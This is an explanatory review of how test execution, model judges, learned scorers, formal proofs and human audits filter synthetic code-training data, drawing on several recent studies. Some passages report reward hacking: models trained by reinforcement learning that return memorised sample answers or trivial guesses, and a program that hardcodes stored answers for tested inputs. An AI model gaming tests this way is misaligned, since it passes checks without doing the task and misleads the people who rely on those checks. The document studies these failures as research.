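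| Passed every test | 42% |

The jump from 2 percent to 37 percent suggests that many of the removed tasks had a more basic fault than difficulty, such as an unclear output format or expected outputs based on a different reading of the problem. Even a slow or incomplete program often handles small inputs, so if difficulty were the main cause of failure, GPT-5 should have passed a few tests on many of these tasks.

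But GPT-5 can also score zero on a sound task. It may misread a difficult statement, or its program may crash on every input. On a task with several valid outputs, a correct program's output could differ from the voted label every time. The published pass rates come from single attempts, and if the removal rule also relied on one attempt, one chance failure was enough to remove a task. The rule therefore probably removed some of the hardest sound tasks along with the broken ones.

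It also misses some broken tasks, such as those whose tests all expect an empty output, because GPT-5 can pass them with a program that prints nothing.

The remaining data was still difficult. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on Codeforces ratings, and it placed 90.4 percent of 1,000 generated tasks at 2400 or 2600, well above the typical contest problem. They treat these ratings as rough estimates. Their manual inspection covered only the fine-tuning data, so it does not show how many of the removed tasks were sound. A newer model might also solve some of the tasks that GPT-5 failed completely, since GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models.

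## Does training on passing samples produce better models?

The execution filter keeps some wrong solutions and drops some correct ones, but it may still improve the training data overall. Researchers test this by comparing student models trained on samples selected in different ways.

The table below covers five such experiments. Four come from SelfCodeAlign, OpenCodeInstruct, X-Coder and the work by Gureja and colleagues at Cohere, all introduced earlier. The fifth comes from *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), a project that ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on training data for reasoning models. The student model in each experiment had about 7 billion parameters.

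| Experiment | Who wrote the tests | Samples per group | Same problems in each group? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCodeAlign | The model that wrote the solutions | 15,600 | No | HumanEval+: passing 65.2, random 61.6, failing 57.9 |
| OpenCodeInstruct | The model that wrote the solutions | 500,000 | No | HumanEval+: passing 78.4, random 77.8, failing 75.3, top-rated by a model judge 80.5 |
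| X-Coder | A model wrote the inputs, and a vote among solutions set the outputs | 64,000 | Not stated | LiveCodeBench: selected 53.4, unselected 47.0 |
| Cohere | A teacher model | 41,000 | Yes | Six benchmarks: passing about 3 points above failing |
| OpenThoughts | Nobody; the filters ran no tests | 31,600 filtered, 63,200 unfiltered | Largely | Three code benchmarks: best filter 27.8, unfiltered 27.4, random half 25.1 |

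In the four experiments that used tests, solutions that did well on the tests made better training data than random or failing ones. The gains over random or unselected solutions ranged from 0.6 to 6.4 points.

Two experiments described earlier also found gains, but neither isolates the effect of the tests. UnitCoder's data combined filtering with repair, and LLM4Cov, from 2026, checked only that the code ran. In another experiment on human-written contest problems, training on failing samples gave better results than training on passing ones, probably because the failing samples came from harder problems.

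### Choosing a solution or dropping a sample

A pipeline can collect several solutions to each problem and choose one that passes the tests, which keeps the problem and should improve its answer. Or it can collect only one solution per problem and drop both the problem and the solution if the solution fails.

As in the earlier example of repeated attempts, choosing among several solutions keeps far more of the hard problems in the dataset, but some of the chosen solutions will be wrong.

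This difference could explain why filtering helped much more in some experiments than in others. If so, the gains should be largest in pipelines that chose among solutions and smallest in those that dropped samples.

### Passing and failing solutions to the same problems

Gureja and colleagues ran the best-controlled test of whether better solutions help when the problems stay the same. For each problem, they generated a "passing" solution and a "failing" one, which on average passed 85 percent and 5 percent of their tests. The student model trained on the passing solutions scored about 3 points higher than the one trained on the failing solutions.

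The experiment does not measure what a developer would gain by filtering, because it has no group of randomly chosen solutions. An unfiltered dataset already contains many passing solutions, so filtering it should help by less than the gap between training on passing solutions and training on failing ones.

In other ways, the 3 points may understate the value of correct solutions. The team's training mixes included 70,000 existing competition samples, so the 41,000 synthetic ones made up only a little over a third of the code data. The experiment also left out problems that the teacher model always or never solved, because each problem needed both a correct and an incorrect solution. The result may therefore not apply to the hardest problems.

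### X-Coder: the best of several candidates

X-Coder's pipeline chooses the candidate solution that best matches the voted labels. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 64,000 tasks with solutions chosen this way and, separately, on the same number of tasks with unselected solutions. The model trained on the chosen solutions scored 6.4 points higher, the largest gain in the table.

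This fits the explanation, since the pipeline usually has eight candidates to choose from. But the procedure also discards some tasks on which its two checks disagree. The paper does not say whether both groups contained the same tasks, so part of the gain could come from removing unclear problems.

The comparison holds the number of training samples constant, but not the compute used to produce them. The team generated 1.6 million long solutions and executed programs about 24 million times to produce the full set of 200,000 samples. With one attempt per task, the same number of solutions would have covered eight times as many tasks.

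In a separate experiment, increasing the number of tasks from 32,000 to 200,000 raised the LiveCodeBench score from 43.7 to 62.7. A developer who can easily write more sound problems might therefore gain more from doing so than from generating extra attempts at existing ones. Wu and colleagues describe training on unselected solutions as a cheaper alternative.

### SelfCodeAlign: choosing and dropping together

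SelfCodeAlign also chooses among several responses per task, but only 15,600 of the 27,700 tasks in the experiment had a response that passed, so the filter dropped 44 percent of the tasks as well.

Wei and colleagues compared the passing responses with a random group of the same size. The pass rates show that the two groups contained different tasks. Across all 27,700 tasks, 24.1 percent of randomly chosen responses passed, which is about 6,700 responses. All of these must belong to the 15,600 tasks that had a passing response. If the random group had covered exactly those tasks, its pass rate would have been about

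6,700 / 15,600 ≈ 43%

The paper reports 24.2 percent, so the random group must have included many tasks for which the model never produced a passing response. Some of those tasks were probably ambiguous or impossible to test. The 3.6-point gain over random selection therefore combines the effects of better responses and different tasks.

Training on fewer tasks did not by itself seem to lower the score. With random selection, the student scored 61.6 whether it was trained on 27,700 tasks or 15,600, so more tasks of the same kind added little at this scale.

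In another comparison, two models trained on responses to the same 74,000 tasks. The one trained on CodeQwen1.5-7B's own filtered responses scored 67.1 on HumanEval+, while the one trained on unfiltered responses from GPT-4o, a much stronger model, scored 65.9. Filtering may have made up for the weaker teacher. But Wei and colleagues also found that a base model can learn better from its own output than from that of a somewhat stronger model, so filtering may explain only part of the result.

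### OpenCodeInstruct: whole samples removed

OpenCodeInstruct has one solution per question, so its filter drops whole samples. Ahmad and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on four sets of 500,000 samples. The model trained on passing samples scored only 0.6 points higher on HumanEval+ and 0.3 points higher on MBPP+ than the model trained on random samples.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute the small gain to a trade-off between correctness and variety. They argue that the filter removes unusual questions whose solutions may be correct but do badly on the generated tests. Every set contained 500,000 samples from the same collection of 5 million, so if variety fell, it was because the passing questions were more alike, not because there were fewer of them.

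There is a simpler explanation for much of the result. The random samples already had a pass rate of 72.4 percent, compared with 24.2 percent in SelfCodeAlign, so the filter had much less to improve. If a student's score rises in proportion to the pass rate of its data, the gain over random selection should be

gain = (1 − pass rate of the random samples) × (passing score − failing score)

| | Pass rate of random samples | Passing minus failing | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
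|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeInstruct | 72.4% | 3.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| SelfCodeAlign | 24.2% | 7.3 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

The calculation ignores differences between the problems in each group and overestimates both gains. It still predicts a much smaller gain for OpenCodeInstruct without assuming any loss of variety.

The result of selecting samples with a model judge fits less well with the idea that dropping problems cancels the benefit. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which had also written the solutions and tests, rated each solution for meeting the requirements, sound logic and attention to edge cases. Keeping only samples with perfect ratings also drops whole samples, yet the student trained on them scored 2.7 points higher than one trained on randomly selected samples. The perfectly rated samples had a pass rate of 77.4 percent, so the judge accepted many solutions that failed tests.

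Dropping samples can therefore work well if the selection rule keeps useful ones. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge did better because its ratings did not depend on whether the code ran. The judge may also have rated clearer questions or better-explained solutions higher, which would help the student whether or not the code was correct.

### OpenThoughts: filters without unit tests

Guha and colleagues concluded that no answer filter was worth using, but their main experiment did not run the code. They took human-written programming questions, had DeepSeek-R1 write up to 16 answers to each, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on different selections:

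| How they selected the answers | Samples | Average score on three code benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Kept all of them | 63,200 | 27.4 |
| Contained a marked block of Python code | 31,600 | 27.8 |
| Resembled DeepSeek-R1's answers more than GPT-4o-mini's, according to a small classifier | 31,600 | 27.2 |
| Eight longest per question | 31,600 | 26.9 |
| Agreed with the most common solution, according to GPT-4o-mini | 31,600 | 26.6 |
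| Eight shortest per question | 31,600 | 26.5 |
| Used only one language, according to GPT-4o-mini | 31,600 | 26.2 |
| Correct, according to GPT-4o-mini | 31,600 | 25.5 |
| Random | 31,600 | 25.1 |
| Had no paragraph over 750 words, according to GPT-4o-mini | 31,600 | 19.6 |

Guha and colleagues mainly compared the filters with keeping every sample, which gave the student model twice as much data. When the datasets were the same size, all but one filter did better than random selection. Filtering for agreement with the most common solution added 1.5 points, and requiring a Python block added 2.7. A developer with a fixed set of answers can reasonably keep them all, but filtering may still help when the number of training samples is limited.

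With up to 16 answers per question, a filter could remove bad answers and still keep most of the questions. Checking for correctness added only 0.4 points, less than the explanation above would lead us to expect. A likely reason is that GPT-4o-mini had to judge a much stronger model's solutions just by reading them.

Gureja and colleagues report that the OpenThoughts team also compared data filtered by model-written unit tests with unfiltered data and found no improvement from filtering. This result is more relevant to the execution filter and is the main evidence here that filtering doesn't help. The team used unit tests to filter the code answers in an earlier OpenThoughts dataset, but did not filter answers in the final dataset of 1.2 million samples.

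The choice of questions mattered more than the choice of answers. The team took questions from 27 sources and had DeepSeek-R1 answer all of them. Average code scores ranged from 2.2 to 27.5, depending on the source. Some sources covered narrow topics such as database queries, so the range would be smaller for ordinary programming exercises alone. But questions from KodCode still gave 23.9, compared with 13.7 for questions produced for StarCoder2 using SelfCodeAlign's method.

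A filter that changes the mix of problems can therefore easily cancel the benefit of better solutions. Harder problems helped in some experiments but not in others. In Gureja and colleagues' experiment, a harder mix raised scores by 6 points. When Guha and colleagues kept only the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated hardest, the student model's average code score was 27.7, compared with 28.6 for random questions.

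### How large the differences are

Converting the scores into numbers of benchmark problems makes their size easier to judge:

| Comparison | Difference in points | Problems in the benchmark | Difference in problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeInstruct, passing and random | 0.6 | 164 | 1 |
| OpenCodeInstruct, top-rated and random | 2.7 | 164 | 4 |
| SelfCodeAlign, passing and random | 3.6 | 164 | 6 |
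| SelfCodeAlign, passing and failing | 7.3 | 164 | 12 |
| X-Coder, selected and unselected | 6.4 | 268 | 17 |
| Cohere, passing and failing | 3 | About 3,900 | About 120 |

OpenCodeInstruct's gain over random selection is too small to show that the filter helped. Training on the passing samples gave slightly higher scores on all four benchmark versions, but HumanEval+ and MBPP+ share most of their problems with HumanEval and MBPP, so the four results are not independent.

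In SelfCodeAlign, the student trained on passing responses solved 107 problems, the one trained on random responses solved 101, and the one trained on failing responses solved 95. The scores are in the expected order, but the strength of the evidence for passing over random responses depends on how many problems only one of those two students solved, and the paper gives only totals. If the better student solved six extra problems and lost none, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. If it gained 13 and lost 7, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 26 percent of the time.

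Repeating the training also matters, because two runs on the same data can produce different student models. Of the five studies, only the one by Gureja and colleagues reports averages over several training runs, three for each dataset. Wu and colleagues averaged eight attempts at each problem, and Guha and colleagues repeated each code benchmark three to six times. Repeated attempts reduce the noise in measuring one trained student, but they don't show how much the results would differ with another training run.

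OpenThoughts gives a rough idea of that variation. At an earlier stage, the team trained a student on another 31,600 unfiltered answers, produced in nearly the same way as the random group in the table. That student scored 25.9 on code, compared with 25.1 for the random group. This 0.8-point gap is twice the gain from GPT-4o-mini's correctness check.

### Why fine-tuning can tolerate wrong code

Training on failing solutions can also improve a model substantially. Before fine-tuning, CodeQwen1.5-7B scored 45.7 on HumanEval+. Training on only the failing responses from SelfCodeAlign raised its score to 57.9, while training on passing ones raised it to 65.2. The gain from failing responses was nearly two-thirds of the gain from passing ones (12.2 points versus 19.5).

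Some of the failing responses were probably correct, because model-written tests reject many correct solutions. But even a wrong solution can show the student how to respond to an instruction, structure a function and use a library. Program A, for example, sorts `xs` instead of `set(xs)`. With that one change, it would be correct for lists with at least two distinct values.

The training objective treats these parts of a response alike. For a task *x* and a response *y* made up of tokens (short pieces of text) y₁, y₂ and so on, supervised fine-tuning minimises

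loss = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here P is the probability the student assigns to the next token of the teacher's response. Each token adds one term to the sum. The formula has no separate term for whether the finished program works.

This matters most when the response contains long reasoning. X-Coder's solutions average about 17,700 tokens, and Wu and colleagues train the student on every token, including the reasoning. If the final program takes up 500 tokens, it accounts for less than 3 percent of the tokens in training. A teacher that analyses the problem well but gets one boundary wrong still produces many useful steps.

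The reasoning can also be wrong from the start, in which case the student learns to imitate a long chain of faulty reasoning. X-Coder gained the most from selecting better solutions, whereas it should have gained little if long reasoning made correctness unimportant. The selection may have removed faulty reasoning as well as faulty code, or favoured solutions that were better in other ways.

Other features of a solution can matter more than passing the tests. Wu and colleagues trained two student models on solutions to the same 200,000 tasks, one from a teacher model that wrote long reasoning and the other from a teacher that wrote short reasoning. After eight epochs, the student trained on long reasoning scored 60.3 on LiveCodeBench and the other scored 43.1. The teachers may have differed in accuracy, so length is not the only possible cause.

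Gureja and colleagues compared student models trained on human-written and synthetic solutions to the same problems and found that their scores differed by at most one point. If the human solutions were more often correct, either that did little to improve the scores or the synthetic solutions had another advantage that offset it.

### Why reinforcement learning may tolerate wrong tests less

In reinforcement learning, the test results directly determine which of the student's own attempts training encourages. X-Coder's reward for a program that runs and passes at least one test is

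reward = 5 × (tests passed) / (all tests)

A program that runs but passes no tests gets a reward of 0, and a response with no usable code gets −2. The student attempts each problem eight times, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

One test in the earlier four-test suite wrongly lists 5 as the answer for [5, 5, 3], so Program A receives 5 points and Program B, which is correct, receives only 3.75. If the eight attempts include both programs, training favours Program A. The wrong test can have the same effect each time the problem is repeated in training.

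Some wrong answer keys don't have this effect. If the test expected 7, both programs would fail it and lose the same 1.25 points. The attempts would keep the same order, and the error would mostly cancel out when training compares them. Wu and colleagues make this argument about their own labels but note that it does not cover errors that depend on the solution, such as a mistake shared by the test and some of the attempts.

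For this reason, they kept their more strongly verified data for reinforcement learning and accepted less certain samples for fine-tuning. They did not test this choice by adding errors at the same rate to both kinds of training. Zhang's leaky-reward experiment found little harm from weak tests in reinforcement learning, but wrong answer keys also penalise correct programs.

Reinforcement learning can also encourage a student model to earn rewards without solving the problem. Wu and colleagues inspected 700 attempts by a model trained this way and found 60 that contained memorised sample answers or returned a constant or similarly trivial guess. All but one of the 60 failed every hidden test in the benchmark. If training rewards each test passed, such a program can still earn some reward when its stored answers match some of the tests.

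## Checks that can be added to test execution

Developers can add checks that don't depend on the model-written tests. A model can review each solution, a scorer trained on better-tested problems can rate it, a verifier can check a proof that it is correct, or people can inspect a random sample.

| Added check | Errors it can catch that tests miss | Errors it can miss too |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge | Faults on untested inputs, slow methods, stored answers, false explanations | A misreading that the judge shares with the model that wrote the tests |
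| Learned scorer | Mistakes that resemble ones that failed reliable tests | Faulty problem statements, unfamiliar mistakes |
| Formal proof | Wrong answers on any input the specification allows | A misreading of the task that the specification repeats |
| Human audit | Any error a careful reader can find | Errors outside the sample, errors that reviewers overlook |

### Models as judges

A model judge reads the problem and the solution and labels the solution correct or incorrect, usually without running it. It can flag errors in code that no test runs, such as the undefined name `Nil` in Program C. It can also flag the false claim that the program never sorts its list.

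Gureja and colleagues replaced the tests with language-model judges. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each picked one solution they judged correct from several for each problem. DeepSeek-V3 had written the solutions, so neither judged its own work. Student models trained on the judges' selections did about as well as one trained on solutions that passed the structured tests, and better than one trained with the minimal tests.

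The selections made by the two judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1-mini, overlapped with the structured-test selection by 32.6 and 32.9 percent, and with each other by 49 percent. Gureja and colleagues suggest that judges capture something that tests don't, but some of the difference could be arbitrary. If a problem has three correct solutions and two perfect selectors each pick one at random, they will agree only a third of the time. The judges also replaced the tests in this experiment, so it doesn't measure what a judge adds to them.

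In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) added a judge after the tests when building a dataset of 3,037 LeetCode problems with solutions in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The judge rejected 19.6 percent of the solutions that had passed every test. It looked for programs that might never finish or would be too slow on large inputs, problems that the small test inputs could not reveal. Its instructions also covered solutions that return stored answers for the tested inputs, as Program D does.

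A rejection rate doesn't measure how many of the rejected programs were faulty. The judge also missed some faults. An expert later reviewed 300 of the finished problems and found a faulty implementation in ten.

An inaccurate LLM judge adds little to test execution. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), GPT-4-turbo accepted 72 percent of the correct Java functions but also 50 percent of the wrong ones. A filter with these rates would multiply the ratio of correct to wrong solutions by only 1.4. GPT-4-turbo rejected some correct functions because it considered them inefficient. The model is long out of date, but newer judges need the same measurement. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports that their verdicts still depend on the model, the task format and the prompt.

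A high overall agreement rate can also overstate how well judges agree about faults. Wang and colleagues had two DeepSeek models check 79 plans for six kinds of fault. The models agreed on 97 percent of the individual decisions, mostly because both found nothing wrong. When at least one model reported a fault, they agreed between 0 and 75 percent of the time, depending on the kind of fault.

### When the judge also wrote the solution

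A model that makes the same error in a solution and its test may repeat the error when used as a judge. For example, if it wrongly counts duplicates in the second-largest-value task, it may approve Program A.

The earlier example of hard problems shows how much this matters. There, 180 correct and 160 wrong solutions passed the tests. Now add a judge that accepts 90 percent of the correct ones:

| | Correct solutions kept | Wrong solutions kept | Purity |
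|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 180 | 160 | 53% |
| Plus a judge that accepts 30 percent of the remaining wrong solutions | 162 | 48 | 77% |
| Plus a judge that accepts 80 percent of them | 162 | 128 | 56% |

A judge that makes most of the same mistakes as the test writer would behave like the one in the last row. It might still look accurate on a random mix of solutions because it would catch the easy errors there, but the tests already remove those errors.

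*Coding Triangle* (2025) gives some evidence of this weakness. When models judged their own test cases, most of their mistakes were accepting wrong cases as correct. QwQ-32B judged official test cases with up to 90 percent accuracy, but those cases were all correct, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored 100 percent.

As with voting, using models from different developers should help but won't make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between related models and also between more accurate ones, so two strong judges may share mistakes even when they come from different developers.

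Adding more judges has limited value for the same reason. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges and found that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for equally correlated measurements gives the same result:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

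As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ. With this correlation, even a thousand judges would therefore be worth fewer than five independent ones.

A same-model judge can still be useful. In OpenCodeInstruct, the model that wrote the solutions and tests also served as the judge, and selecting by its ratings improved the student model.

### Scorers trained on reliable tests

A judge relies on what a model has already learned about code. A developer can also train a model specifically to score solutions, using problems with trustworthy tests, and then apply it to problems without them. Such a scorer is called a reward model because it usually supplies the reward in reinforcement learning.

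For CodeScaler, Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepCoder, a collection of 24,000 problems with verified tests. They kept the attempts the model made during training, which ranged from poor to good. An attempt counted as correct if it passed every test and wrong otherwise. They also added solutions to other problems as wrong answers, so that the scorer's output would depend on the task as well as the code.

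The scorer gives each solution *c* to a problem *q* a number r(q, c). For a correct solution c⁺ and a wrong one c⁻, training treats the difference between their scores as a probability that c⁺ is the better one:

P(c⁺ is better) = σ(r(q, c⁺) − r(q, c⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of two points gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the scorer to raise this probability across many pairs.

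The team then trained new students with reinforcement learning, using either test results or CodeScaler's scores as the reward. When CodeScaler supplied the reward, a parser first checked the syntax, and code that failed received the lowest possible reward. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks:

| Training problems | Student | Reward from tests | Reward from CodeScaler |
|---|---|---|---|
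| DeepCoder (verified tests) | 8B | 37.0 | 38.6 |
| | 14B | 39.1 | 43.4 |
| KodCode (synthetic tests) | 8B | 33.5 | 35.3 |
| | 14B | 37.7 | 39.4 |
| rStar-Coder (synthetic tests) | 8B | 35.4 | 36.1 |
| | 14B | 38.4 | 40.6 |

CodeScaler did better than the tests in all six comparisons, by 0.6 to 2.2 points on the synthetic datasets. It also did better on DeepCoder, where the tests were reliable, so replacing faulty tests can't be the only reason for the gains. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gains to CodeScaler's finer-grained reward, since the tests gave only a pass or a fail.

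The scorer also makes it possible to train on problems without tests. Zhu and colleagues added 20,000 such problems to DeepCoder's 24,000 and report that this increased the 8B model's gain over its untrained score from 13.6 points to 14.6.

How well the scorer works as a reward depends on the quality of its own training labels. The team trained a second scorer on attempts labelled by KodCode's synthetic tests, then used each scorer to train a student on the rStar-Coder problems. Across the three benchmarks reported, the student averaged 23.7 with the original scorer and 21.2 with the second. Using rStar-Coder's own tests as the reward gave 22.0, so the scorer trained on poor tests did slightly worse than running the tests that came with the problems.

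These experiments measure CodeScaler as a reward, not as a filter for fine-tuning data, but Zhu and colleagues also used it to choose the best of eight solutions, which is close to filtering. It performed about as well as a method that writes and runs eight tests per problem, and took 0.31 seconds per problem instead of 3.20. In a separate check on Qwen3-8B-Base's attempts at DeepCoder problems, the solution CodeScaler scored highest was correct about 80 percent of the time. The rate may be lower on new exercises, because CodeScaler was trained on the same model's attempts at the same problems.

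### Proving a solution correct

A test checks one input at a time, while a formal proof covers every input that a specification allows. The specification consists of a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which defines what the output must satisfy.

For a program that returns the larger of two whole numbers *a* and *b*, the precondition can allow any pair, and the postcondition could require that the result *m* is at least *a*, at least *b*, and equal to one of them. If the program returns *a* when a ≥ b and *b* otherwise, checking those two cases proves it correct for all of the infinitely many possible inputs. When a ≥ b, the postcondition requires a ≥ a, a ≥ b, and that *a* equals *a* or *b*, all of which hold. The same reasoning applies when a < b and the result is *b*.

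Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, automates this kind of reasoning. For a program *s*, a precondition *P* and a postcondition *Q*, it works out wp(s, Q), the weakest condition under which *s* is sure to finish with *Q* true. It then asks an automatic solver to prove

P ⇒ wp(s, Q)

Harder programs need hints, such as a statement of what stays true each time a loop repeats.

The proof is only as good as the specification. If the postcondition above omitted the requirement that *m* equal *a* or *b*, Dafny could also verify a program that returns |a| + |b|. The second-largest-value task offers more ways to go wrong:

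| Fault in the specification | A wrong program that could pass the verifier |
|---|---|
| The precondition allows only lists of two or more different numbers | Program A |
| The postcondition requires only that the result appear in the list | A program that returns the first item |
| The postcondition counts duplicates | Program A, with a check for short lists |

In the first row, the proof does not cover [5, 5, 3] because the precondition excludes it. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* that excluding valid inputs can make verification artificially easy. When they had models write their own specifications and then code to match them, the specifications were a major bottleneck.

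*ATLAS* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) used several safeguards against bad specifications while producing 2,751 verified Dafny programs. The pipeline started from contest problems with known Python solutions and tests, and a model wrote a specification for each problem. The specification had to accept the known correct outputs, and it should reject altered ones. For example, if the correct output for [5, 5, 3] is 3, the specification would have to accept 3 and reject 5. The second check was needed because repeated error correction tended to weaken the postconditions. The pipeline then froze the specification so that the model couldn't make the proof easier by weakening the requirements.

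These checks rely on trusted outputs, which newly invented exercises lack. If the answer key wrongly listed 5, the same check would favour a specification that counts duplicates.

Filtering by proof also skews the data toward easy problems, as filtering by execution does. ATLAS succeeded on 47 percent of the easy problems and 20 percent of the very hard ones. Easy problems made up 52 percent of the problems with a difficulty rating but 69 percent of the successes. Fine-tuning on the verified programs raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score from 15.8 to 65.8 percent on DafnySynthesis, a benchmark for writing verified programs. This shows that the data was useful, but it is not a comparison of verified programs with unverified ones.

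### Proofs about the wrong specification

The AuXSpec project shows how a proof can succeed when the specification is wrong. Each problem in its dataset has two postconditions. One describes a correct answer in the most natural mathematical terms, which a computer often can't evaluate directly. Lean can run the other on test cases. An equivalence theorem states that the two agree on every valid input, so that test results for the second also apply to the first.

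Wang and colleagues tried to prove this theorem for all 3,037 problems, after every problem had passed its tests and the model judges. The attempts exposed errors in 31 problems. An expert then compared 300 problems with their original descriptions and found errors in 21. An attempt to prove an implementation correct revealed one more, for a total of 22. In nine of the 300 problems, the team had already proved the equivalence theorem for a wrong specification, because both postconditions contained the same misunderstanding.

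Proof attempts also caught errors that the expert had overlooked. One postcondition contained a formula of the form

∀ i, i < n → A ↔ B

A reader would take `i < n → A ↔ B` to mean "for every *i* below *n*, A holds exactly when B does", but Lean parses it as `(i < n → A) ↔ B`. The resulting postcondition rejected every output, so the theorem could not be proved.

Once the specifications had been corrected, language-model agents proved all 300 implementations correct. The median proof was about 160 lines long. For problems of this size, getting the specification right is now a bigger obstacle than finding the proof.

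Voting among several model-written specifications can still select a wrong one. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a model 30 times to specify a task about finding the last place where a list decreases, or returning −1 if there is none. The most common answer, given eight times, wrongly allowed −1 for every list, and only five specifications were correct.

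Their remedy is to make the model express the task in two artificial languages that break formulas into differently shaped pieces, and to accept a specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. On LiveCodeBench, the accepted specifications that allowed all known correct outputs rejected 96.2 percent of buggy programs, compared with 78.3 percent for the best alternative method. The two versions can still share a misreading of the task, but the model is less likely to repeat a mistake when it has to build the formula differently.

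### Auditing a random sample

People can't read every sample in a large dataset, but a random sample is enough to estimate how many solutions are wrong. In Wu and colleagues' hand check of 150 X-Coder tasks, 19 of the selected solutions were wrong. The estimated error rate is

p̂ = 19 / 150 ≈ 12.7%

Another random sample would probably have given a slightly different number. The standard error measures how much such estimates typically vary:

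SE = √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n) = √(0.127 × 0.873 / 150) ≈ 2.7 percentage points

A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

12.7% ± 1.96 × 2.7 ≈ 7% to 18%

In a dataset of 200,000 samples, that range corresponds to roughly 15,000 to 36,000 wrong solutions.

The width of the interval depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the dataset size, as long as the sample is a small part of the dataset. Halving the width takes four times as many solutions, or 600. To estimate this error rate to within two percentage points, reviewers would need to check about 1,060. If reviewers found no errors in 150 solutions, the true rate could still be as high as 2 percent, by the same calculation as for random tests.

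The same method can estimate how many errors remain in AuXSpec. The team found errors in 22 of the 300 problems it reviewed, which gives an interval of about 4 to 10 percent for the error rate. It corrected those errors, but if the other 2,737 problems have a similar error rate, between about 120 and 280 of them contain an error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the training problems need their own reviewed sample.

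These intervals account for sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes. Every error the AuXSpec reviewer recorded came with a test case that exposed it, a written explanation and a corrected file, so each finding is easy to check. In a separate audit of 100 model-written specifications, two reviewers worked without seeing the test results or the judges' verdicts. Both checked the same 20 specifications as part of the audit, and they agreed on all 20.

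Auditing solutions that the filter dropped is also worthwhile. In the earlier example of easy problems, 620 of 1,000 solutions passed the tests. Suppose reviewers find that 87 percent of the kept solutions and 16 percent of the dropped ones are correct. Then about 540 correct solutions passed and 60 didn't, while 80 wrong ones passed and 320 didn't. From these counts, the developer can calculate that the filter passes 90 percent of correct solutions and 20 percent of wrong ones.

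Audited samples can then be used to test other checks. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to measure judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share. The most useful set for a judge that will run after the tests contains only solutions that passed them.

### What to record with a dataset

The best filter depends on how the tests were written and what the data is for, so a dataset is more useful if it includes the rejected samples and the information needed to filter them again:

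| What to record | What a user can do with it |
|---|---|
| The full test suite, with time and memory limits | Rerun the tests, repair them or add new ones |
| Which model wrote the inputs, expected outputs and solution, and what it could see at the time | Look for likely shared errors |
| The result of each test, including crashes and timeouts | Choose a pass threshold or ignore a faulty test |
| The number of attempts and repairs | Allow for solutions that passed after many tries |
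| The audited error rate, with the sample size and the filter in use | Estimate how many wrong solutions remain |

Individual test results give more information than an overall pass rate like the one in OpenCodeInstruct. Suppose two solutions to the second-largest-value task each pass nine tests out of ten. One fails because a test wrongly lists 5 as the answer for [5, 5, 3], and the other because it crashes on [7]. A user who can see which test each solution failed can keep the first and drop the second.

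An audited error rate applies only to the filter reviewers used when they measured it. If the dataset includes the verdict on each audited sample, a user who changes the filter's threshold can recalculate the rate from the audited samples that still pass.
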